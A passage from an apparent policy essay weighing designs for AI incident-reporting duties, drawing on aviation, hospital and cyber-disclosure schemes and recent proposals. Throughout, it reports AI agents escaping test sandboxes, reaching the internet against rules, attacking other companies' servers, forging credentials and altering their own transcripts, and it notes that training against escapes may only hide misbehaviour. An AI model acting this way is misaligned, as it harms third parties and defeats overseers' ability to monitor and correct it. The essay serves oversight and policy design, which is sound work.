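At first, some companies disclosed more than the rule required. In January 2024 Microsoft reported an intrusion under the new heading for material incidents, although it had not concluded that the intrusion was material. In May the SEC's director of corporation finance, Erik Gerding, asked companies to keep that heading for incidents they had judged material and to report others under a general one. Companies then began reporting doubtful cases under the general heading.

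After May 2024 some companies were using a different part of the form, so anyone who counts only filings under the mandatory heading might see a decline and mistake it for growing secrecy. The same could happen if California narrowed or clarified its definition of a critical safety incident. An authority that changes its definition should therefore publish its figures under both the old version and the new.

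The clarification also shows that a vague duty combined with heavy penalties can lead to over-reporting. Some of the first companies to file under the SEC's rule reported more than they had to, whereas critics of an AI reporting duty predict that companies would report too little. The companies may have over-reported because attackers or customers might have revealed the intrusion anyway, and an unnecessary filing would have done them little harm by comparison.

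Companies have concealed attacks, however. In a 2018 study, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that US companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent after a disclosed attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld attack came to light. The researchers infer that managers tended to withhold the more serious attacks. They also estimate that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40 per cent chance of one.

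Part of the larger fall may have been investors' reaction to the concealment, so the difference probably overstates how much worse the hidden attacks were. The study also predates the four-day rule. Companies then had only a more general obligation to disclose material information, which left managers more room to wait. The findings are not encouraging for relying on that general obligation instead of a specific duty.

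State laws provide more direct evidence of a reporting duty's effects. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim describe, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent on average. Companies may have protected data better because they expected to have to disclose breaches. If so, a reporting duty can reduce harm even when nobody learns anything from the reports.

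Kesari also found that companies read the definition of a reportable breach as narrowly as its wording allowed, which is what critics would predict. Some states did not require notice if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies relied on this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. In states that amended the definition to close this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 per cent.

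Disclosure rules designed for investors are poorly suited to sandbox failures. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the SEC's approach to material AI incidents, such as major service outages and errors that require a company to compensate or help many customers. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server may cost its developer very little. Google's parent company is listed, but it could reasonably decide that Gemini's attacks on three other companies would not affect its share price. The SEC's rule doesn't cover companies that haven't sold shares to the public.

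### A confidential duty for critical infrastructure

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It directs companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. They must report ransom payments within 24 hours.

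In return, CIRCIA exempts the reports from public-records requests and preserves any legal privilege in their contents. Plaintiffs cannot use a report as evidence, and regulators generally cannot base enforcement on information they have only because the company reported it. As in aviation, regulators can still act on the same facts if they learn them another way.

A company that doesn't report an attack risks losing this protection. CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators. Suppose a power company and a bank suffer the same attack. The power company reports within 72 hours, so its account can't easily be used against it. The bank keeps quiet until CISA subpoenas its records, which may then go to its regulator. The two are treated differently because only the power company reported the attack on time.

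An AI reporting duty modelled on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would make reporting safer for companies and silence riskier. Economic theory suggests that a duty must do both if companies are to search for failures and report them. CIRCIA offers little evidence on whether companies respond this way, because its duty binds no one until the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issues a detailed rule, and CISA had not finished that rule three years after the law passed. A legislature that lets an agency define what must be reported may avoid fixing the definition too early, but it may also wait a long time for one.

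### What made people report

The table lists the main schemes. The reporters differ greatly from row to row, so the numbers are not directly comparable across rows.

| Scheme | Is there a duty? | Recipient | Confidential? | Protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA programme of 1975 | No | The regulator | Pilots did not trust it to be | Waiver of discipline | Few reports or none |
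| ASRS, from 1976 | No | NASA | Yes, NASA removes names | Use immunity and a waiver | Over 5,000 reports a year at first, and 106,087 in 2023 |
| Rail version of ASRS | No | NASA | Yes | Similar to ASRS | 23 of 800 companies joined |
| Danish Act on Patient Safety | Yes | Health authorities | Yes | No punishment for having reported | No earlier national count for comparison |
| US hospitals' own systems | Varies | The hospital | Varies | Varies | Captured about 14 per cent of harmful events in one study |
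| SEC rule on cyber incidents | Yes, if the company judges the incident material | Investors and the public | No | Very little | Companies moved doubtful cases to a general heading after 2024 |
| CIRCIA | Yes, once CISA's rule takes effect | CISA | Yes | Limits on use in lawsuits and enforcement | No finished rule in its first three years |

The best-supported explanation for why individuals report is that they trust the recipient not to use the report against them. Pilots reported to NASA when they would not report to the FAA, even though both schemes were voluntary and offered a waiver of penalties. Confidentiality and use immunity matter because they give reporters good reason for that trust. The waiver seems to matter less, since reporting grew after the government narrowed it.

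A legal duty to report does not explain the change in aviation, because there was none before or after it. Companies, however, seem to need a duty more than pilots do. Nearly all rail companies stayed out of the scheme that depended on their consent, while device manufacturers, which are required to report, supply most of the reports in their field. But none of these cases compares the same companies with and without a duty.

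However much people trust the authorities, they won't report something they haven't noticed or don't think is reportable. This was the largest problem in the study of US hospitals, and companies deliberately exploit a similar gap when they use the encryption loophole. A clear definition of what must be reported fixes both problems. Even an engineer who trusted the authorities completely would be unable to apply California's test of deception.

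None of the three fields strongly supports the prediction that a reporting duty would make companies disclose less than they do voluntarily. The closest support is hospital leaders' worry about their internal reports. The cases do support the narrower claim that people report less to an authority that can punish them. California's officials may pass a developer's report on to other agencies, so the developer's lawyer would be about as wary of them as pilots were of the FAA.

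### Where the comparison with AI fails

After ASRS removes a pilot's name from a report, the pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if one reported that 1,200 agents in a hacking test had found a shared message board, its rivals would guess which company it was. Removing the name would work better for more common failures. For example, if several developers had used the same contractor's sandbox with the same open connection, an alert could warn the rest without revealing who had found it first.

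ASRS also relies on individuals who describe their own mistakes. A pilot can decide on her own to report, and she has a personal stake in safety because, as Reynard points out, accidents can endanger pilots too. A report from an AI developer has to go through an engineer, a manager and a lawyer, none of whom is in danger if an agent breaks into someone else's server. Developers would probably behave more like the railway companies that declined to join a NASA reporting scheme than the pilots who embraced one.

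The conditions of the pilots' waiver would also suit a company poorly. A pilot may go a whole career without a violation, but a developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests. After a single finding of violation, it would lose the waiver for five years, perhaps just when it had started looking for failures more carefully. The waiver also excludes crimes and accidents. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have been a crime if a person had done it, so OpenAI would have received no waiver for it. The forbidden internet access in May would have been a better candidate.

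One condition that would suit AI rather well is that the pilot's ten days can start when she should have known about a violation, even if she didn't. On that test, OpenAI's time to report the message board would arguably have started with the alert on 27 June and run out on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A deadline that can start before actual discovery removes some of the advantage of not looking for violations.

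Wei and Heim add other doubts about importing the system. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works very closely with the airlines, and a similar relationship between an AI authority and a few powerful companies could leave the companies in charge.

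The small number of developers also makes unverified reports less useful. NASA can leave individual accounts unchecked because it has thousands of others to compare them with. An authority that received a dozen reports a year from five developers would need to know whether each was true. For serious sandbox failures, the NTSB may therefore be a better model than ASRS. It investigates accidents itself and lets the companies involved take part. Wei and Heim note that this gives companies a reason to cooperate, because taking part gives them access to what the investigators learn.

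## Proposals for a duty that does not discourage candour

Several proposals for AI incident reporting include an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. These proposals would all inform governments of more failures than the state laws do, but they differ on which failures to cover and what to promise companies that report them. Some other proposals would not require companies to report at all.

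Two months after the Hugging Face breach, GovAI made seven recommendations. It proposed extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and plan how to fix each failure. Officials would check that they had done so and make sure other developers learned from the failures. GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some consequences of its own report if the report is prompt and complete.

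*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national hub for voluntary reports. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published the plan two years before the breach.

### A voluntary hub

Companies, researchers and members of the public could send reports to the hub, including reports of near misses. NIST would probably run it, because it works closely with companies and doesn't enforce rules, much as NASA receives pilots' reports without regulating pilots. The hub's form would allow detailed reports but require very little information, and contributors could withhold their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. A company that let the hub share a redacted version of its report might in return see more of the other reports, or see them sooner.

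Voluntary reporting avoids many of the problems that critics expect from a duty. A company has no reason to argue over a definition that imposes nothing on it, or to stop looking for failures that it may keep to itself. But a reluctant company need not report. Croxton and colleagues expect companies to report because doing so builds public trust and earns goodwill from enforcement agencies. They also say the hub's staff might share reports with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution. Developers that the commission is already investigating would want to know what those steps were before reporting.

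*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the hub as a way to keep policymakers informed while preserving valuable uses of AI. Experience so far is discouraging. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 hoping that companies and governments would also collect and share such data. Eight years later this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames companies' fear of liability. His database is public, so a confidential hub might do better. The centres at NIST and the National Security Agency that have invited voluntary reports since October 2026 will be a fairer test if they publish how many they receive.

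Developers can also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its member companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this led to concrete safety improvements in the first year. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet against the rules in May 2026, but Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI did not share the warning through the Forum, or sharing it did not prompt Anthropic to search.

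### Learning from failures and punishing them

According to Wei and Heim, anyone who designs a reporting system has to settle seven things:

- its goal, which may be to learn from failures or to hold somebody accountable for them;
- who sends reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or rights;
- how far a risk must have developed, from a mere hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
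- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of the other design choices. A system for learning needs people to volunteer their mistakes, and they will stop if the body receiving the reports fines them. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to build separate systems.

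Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and the public could report incidents too. The voluntary channel reduces the damage from an outdated definition of a reportable incident, since officials may still hear about events the definition misses. Dixon and Frase add that the voluntary channel may also make companies less hostile to the duty.

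The Forum points out that under such combinations, a company will share less if its voluntary disclosures may trigger a legal duty. For example, a developer might mention an odd event through the voluntary channel and learn that it should have filed a mandatory report three weeks earlier. A legislature could prevent this by counting a prompt voluntary report as compliance, whichever channel it came through.

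The public channel will probably receive only a minority of complaints. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 per cent had told a government agency. If people affected by AI agents behave similarly, the moderator of a hijacked wiki is more likely to write to OpenAI than to a regulator. A duty could therefore require developers to keep outsiders' complaints and include them in their reports.

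Dixon and Frase also say that mandatory reporting has coincided with higher reporting rates, a better safety culture and fewer adverse events where it was adopted. That is encouraging, but organisations that already took safety seriously may have accepted a duty more readily.

### Which events to cover

The Forum wants a narrow duty. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and says that broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also wants companies to help define what they must report. Companies know their systems best, but they have an interest in a definition that covers very little.

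Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks. This could be an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Arnold and Llerena would reserve narrower definitions for duties that demand more work.

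Their approach leaves some room for argument, because a developer can always claim to have expected an event. A failure of security is easier to establish. Wei and Heim note that a definition can depend on outcomes, on how a system behaved or on a breach of procedure, and leave open which suits AI best. For sandbox failures, a breach of procedure looks most promising. An engineer can compare the network log with the list of machines the agent was allowed to contact, without working out what the agent was trying to do. This test would miss the UK AI Security Institute's case, in which the agents were allowed to use the internet, so it would need a second rule on unauthorised actions against real people.

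A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes close to this. Representatives introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, the bill uses the states' term "critical safety incident" but makes three kinds of event reportable within 72 hours even if nobody is harmed: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of its developer, and loss of control. The commentary takes any escape from a sandbox to be a loss of control, but recommends that the bill say so explicitly. Even that wording might not cover Anthropic's July cases, because the sandbox was open from the start.

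The same commentary notes that a duty to report every escape would push developers to train models not to attempt one. As the federal agencies recognised in October, such training may only make misbehaviour harder to detect. Outsiders would see fewer reports whether misbehaviour had become rarer or just harder to detect.

A broad definition still needs revising as models change, and Arnold and Llerena would let an agency do this. But agencies can be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. A legislature could avoid such a delay by writing into the law a simple definition that applies until the agency replaces it.

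Dixon and Frase want a single authoritative classification because US states adopted a list of serious medical events in different ways, which made national figures hard to compile. A standard classification makes reports comparable, but it also gives people a reason to keep old categories. Reports that record plain facts, such as what an agent had permission to do and what it did, would help with both problems because officials could reclassify old reports whenever the categories changed.

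### How much to ask for, and how often

The more events a duty covers, the less it can reasonably require in each report. The Forum warns that setting a deadline as if a company had already found the root cause will produce unreliable reports or put an unrealistic burden on the company. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with containing the event, with the fuller report to follow once the event is over or when officials ask for it.

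They also list what the public still needed to know about the Hugging Face breach when they wrote in July: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task put on the agents, whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, and what it would change before restarting the tests. Few developers could answer these questions within 72 hours, but all could eventually, and the answers would be much more useful than California's short description.

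Too many reports can also leave an authority without time to follow up the ones that need it. Suppose it receives 200 reports a week. An analyst needs half an hour to read each one, and ten of them need two days of follow-up each. This takes 260 hours, or six and a half full-time analysts. If a lower threshold brings in 2,000 reports but still only ten that need follow-up, the authority needs 29 analysts. With seven, it could spend about eight minutes on each report and would have no time left for follow-up.

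Few legislatures will pay for 29 analysts. The FRONTIER Act provides no money for the official who would receive its reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Croxton and colleagues estimate their voluntary hub would cost $10m to $25m a year.

Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise some events and report them periodically. A developer might send a monthly count of blocked connection attempts but report an escape individually. They cite METR's argument that periodic reporting also reduces the temptation to rush an assessment before releasing a model. However, a total can hide a common cause. If five developers each report one open connection, officials won't discover that the same contractor built all five sandboxes unless developers have to say who built them.

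Duplicate reports waste staff time too. Wei and Heim count at least 45 US federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies. Governments could share reports instead of each demanding its own. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU AI Act already allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so US officials could learn from what developers report to the EU.

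### What a safe harbour should protect

An agent might leave its sandbox through an open connection that the developer's engineers had noticed three weeks earlier and put off closing, and then delete part of another company's database. A useful report would mention the delay, because officials need to know why developers leave known security holes open.

The database's owner could use that sentence to argue that the developer was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. A prosecutor or regulator could use it too. The developer's lawyer has good reason to keep the delay out of the report, and perhaps to discourage engineers from writing such things down. The owner might get the engineers' notes anyway through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other, but a candid report would show the owner which notes to ask for.

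McGregor thinks this danger is growing, and cites a March 2026 jury verdict that held Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the result. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would not learn about the incidents.

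A government could promise not to punish a developer for a missing safeguard or a late discovery if the developer reported the failure promptly after discovering it. This may shield negligence, because a developer that saved $2m by not monitoring its sandboxes could report the resulting breach and keep the money. GovAI's plans for fixing failures suggest that the authority could waive the penalty the first time, but not if the developer had already promised to fix the same weakness and had not done so.

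The law could also keep the report out of court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but the result is some evidence that this protection matters. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from other evidence, which is hard if they don't know an AI agent was involved. The protection should therefore cover the report but not the logs and notes behind it, and the developer should have to tell the victim what its agent did.

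A government could also offer confidentiality alone. Companies would gain the least from this, since the recipient of a report could still fine them, and it could keep the facts from victims and from other developers with the same fault. Companies already have ways to withhold such facts. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers using court orders and confidential settlements to avoid revealing product defects.

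Some proposals would protect more than the report. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) examines immunity from liability in return for precautions such as outside audits and disclosure. If that immunity covered the harm itself, the database's owner would have to bear the loss caused by somebody else's agent. Kolt and colleagues suggest a narrower safe harbour against liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme.

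How much a safe harbour should protect depends on whether anyone was hurt. A generous one does little harm after a near miss, because no victim needs the report as evidence. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. If an agent has done damage, the case for protecting more than the report itself is much weaker. Haykel also considers no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without determining who was to blame. This would reduce the conflict between candour and compensation, since victims would not need a developer's admissions to be paid. But developers would have less reason to be careful unless those with more claims paid more into the scheme.

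Nobody has yet tested any of these arrangements on frontier developers, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. An authority could offer full protection for reported near misses for a year and compare the reports it receives with earlier ones. It could also check whether outsiders still find failures that developers missed or hid.

### Making silence risky

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky, but a developer may still prefer to stay silent if nobody is likely to find out. Governments can change this incentive without penalising companies that come forward.

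A reporting duty can start with a requirement to keep records. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and Dixon and Frase suggest automatic recording, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that could capture a model's surroundings and technical state during an incident. If records are required, a developer can't protect itself by writing less down, because a missing record is a violation. Inspectors could check a random sample of test runs. If a developer had deleted the logs for 5 per cent of its runs, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one run with missing logs. The inspectors would need a reliable list of runs to sample from, perhaps one they could compare with the developer's computing bills. Dixon and Frase warn that automatic recording raises security concerns and may capture proprietary data, so the rules would also have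 to limit who could read the logs.

Records are of little use if the developer never examines them. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments. For sandboxes, the minimum might be to monitor outgoing traffic and review a sample of transcripts after each test. A developer that skipped these checks would break the rules even if nothing had gone wrong, so it would have much less to gain from not knowing about failures.

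Better attribution would help victims. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If a developer's test traffic carried an identifier that outsiders could trace, a victim could contact the developer directly, and the developer would expect this. Network equipment that the agent could not reach would have to add the identifier, since the agents in the July breach forged credentials and altered their own transcripts. Attribution would help little with near misses, which may have no victim to trace them.

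Outside investigators can examine what a developer has overlooked or left out if they can demand documents. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act for creating a body to receive reports without giving it the power to investigate them. It compares this body with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. In 2024 the board produced a thorough analysis of an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange email service, although it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The board was not established by statute, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating attacks on telecoms companies. A body that investigates AI developers would need legal powers and its own basis in statute, particularly if its findings might embarrass the government or a favoured company.

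Employees often know about a failure before any of these outsiders. Croxton and colleagues propose protecting people who report to their hub from retaliation, and mention reports that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from speaking out. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, but the bill that reached Congress does not. An employee could therefore lose her job for using the bill's confidential channel.

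Without protection, insiders may wait until they leave to speak out. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned before publishing his criticism that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in his newsletter on AI. Robinson also argued that the problem went beyond specific rules to the companies' culture. He may be right, but culture depends partly on what happens to people who report bad news. A legislature could strengthen their position by giving the developer a safe harbour only if its own report arrived before an employee's. Managers who heard about a failure would then have a reason to report it quickly and little to gain from silencing the engineer who found it. Protection for employees who report failures should also cover contractors.

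Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers make a payment before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. If the payment were $50m and $10m came back each year, a developer caught hiding a failure in the third year would lose the remaining $30m. Officials would still have to show that the developer had hidden the failure rather than missed it, which is another reason to require logs.

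### One near miss under three designs

The made-up furniture company from earlier shows how these designs differ. Its agent again tries to book a lorry from a real haulage firm through a connection that a contractor left open, but this time the firm's website rejects the agent's fictitious payment card, so the firm doesn't send a lorry. Software monitoring the outgoing traffic raises an alert, and an engineer finds the open connection. The contractor has supplied the same environment to four other developers, one of which is about to use it for a hacking test.

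The table compares a duty that applies only to harm, a broad duty with a safe harbour, and a voluntary hub. The broad duty combines GovAI's coverage of near misses with the short first notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest. It also requires developers to keep logs and to notify anyone whose systems an agent has reached.

| | Duty based on harm | Broad duty with a safe harbour | Voluntary hub |
|---|---|---|---|
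| Must the developer report? | No, because nobody suffered harm | Yes, because the agent reached a machine it had no permission to contact | No |
| What does it record? | Whatever its own policy requires, perhaps only "broken test" | The network log, the transcript and a short account | Whatever its own policy requires, plus anything it enters on the hub's form |
| Who learns of it? | The engineer, and perhaps her manager and the contractor | The authority, the haulage firm, the contractor and, through an alert, the other four developers | The hub and its contributors, if the developer chooses to report |
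| What does the public see? | Probably nothing | An entry in a periodic summary, without the developer's name | Possibly a redacted entry |
| What does the developer risk by reporting? | Questions it could have avoided | Few consequences, since the safe harbour covers the near miss | Some scrutiny, depending on whom the hub tells |
| What does it risk by staying silent? | Nothing under the duty | A penalty and the loss of the safe harbour | Nothing from the hub |

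Under the duty based on harm, the developer can behave responsibly and still leave the others exposed. It closes its own connection and complains to the contractor, but the other four developers depend on the contractor to admit the mistake to its customers. If the contractor doesn't, the hacking test goes ahead with the connection open, and officials may first hear of the fault after an agent has used it to attack somebody.

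The voluntary hub would work as well as the broad duty if the developer reported promptly. The developer might, since the event is only slightly embarrassing and was the contractor's fault. But the warning mainly benefits the developer's competitors, and the contractor may ask the developer to keep quiet. If the developer takes two weeks to decide, the hacking test may already be over.

The broad duty also has drawbacks. The engineer has to file a notice about a failed booking, and an official has to read it among many others that reveal nothing. The notice is useful only if that official spots the contractor's name and contacts its other customers before the hacking test begins. All three designs also depend on the software that raised the first alert. Without it, the run might have passed as an ordinary failed booking, and nobody would have had anything to report.
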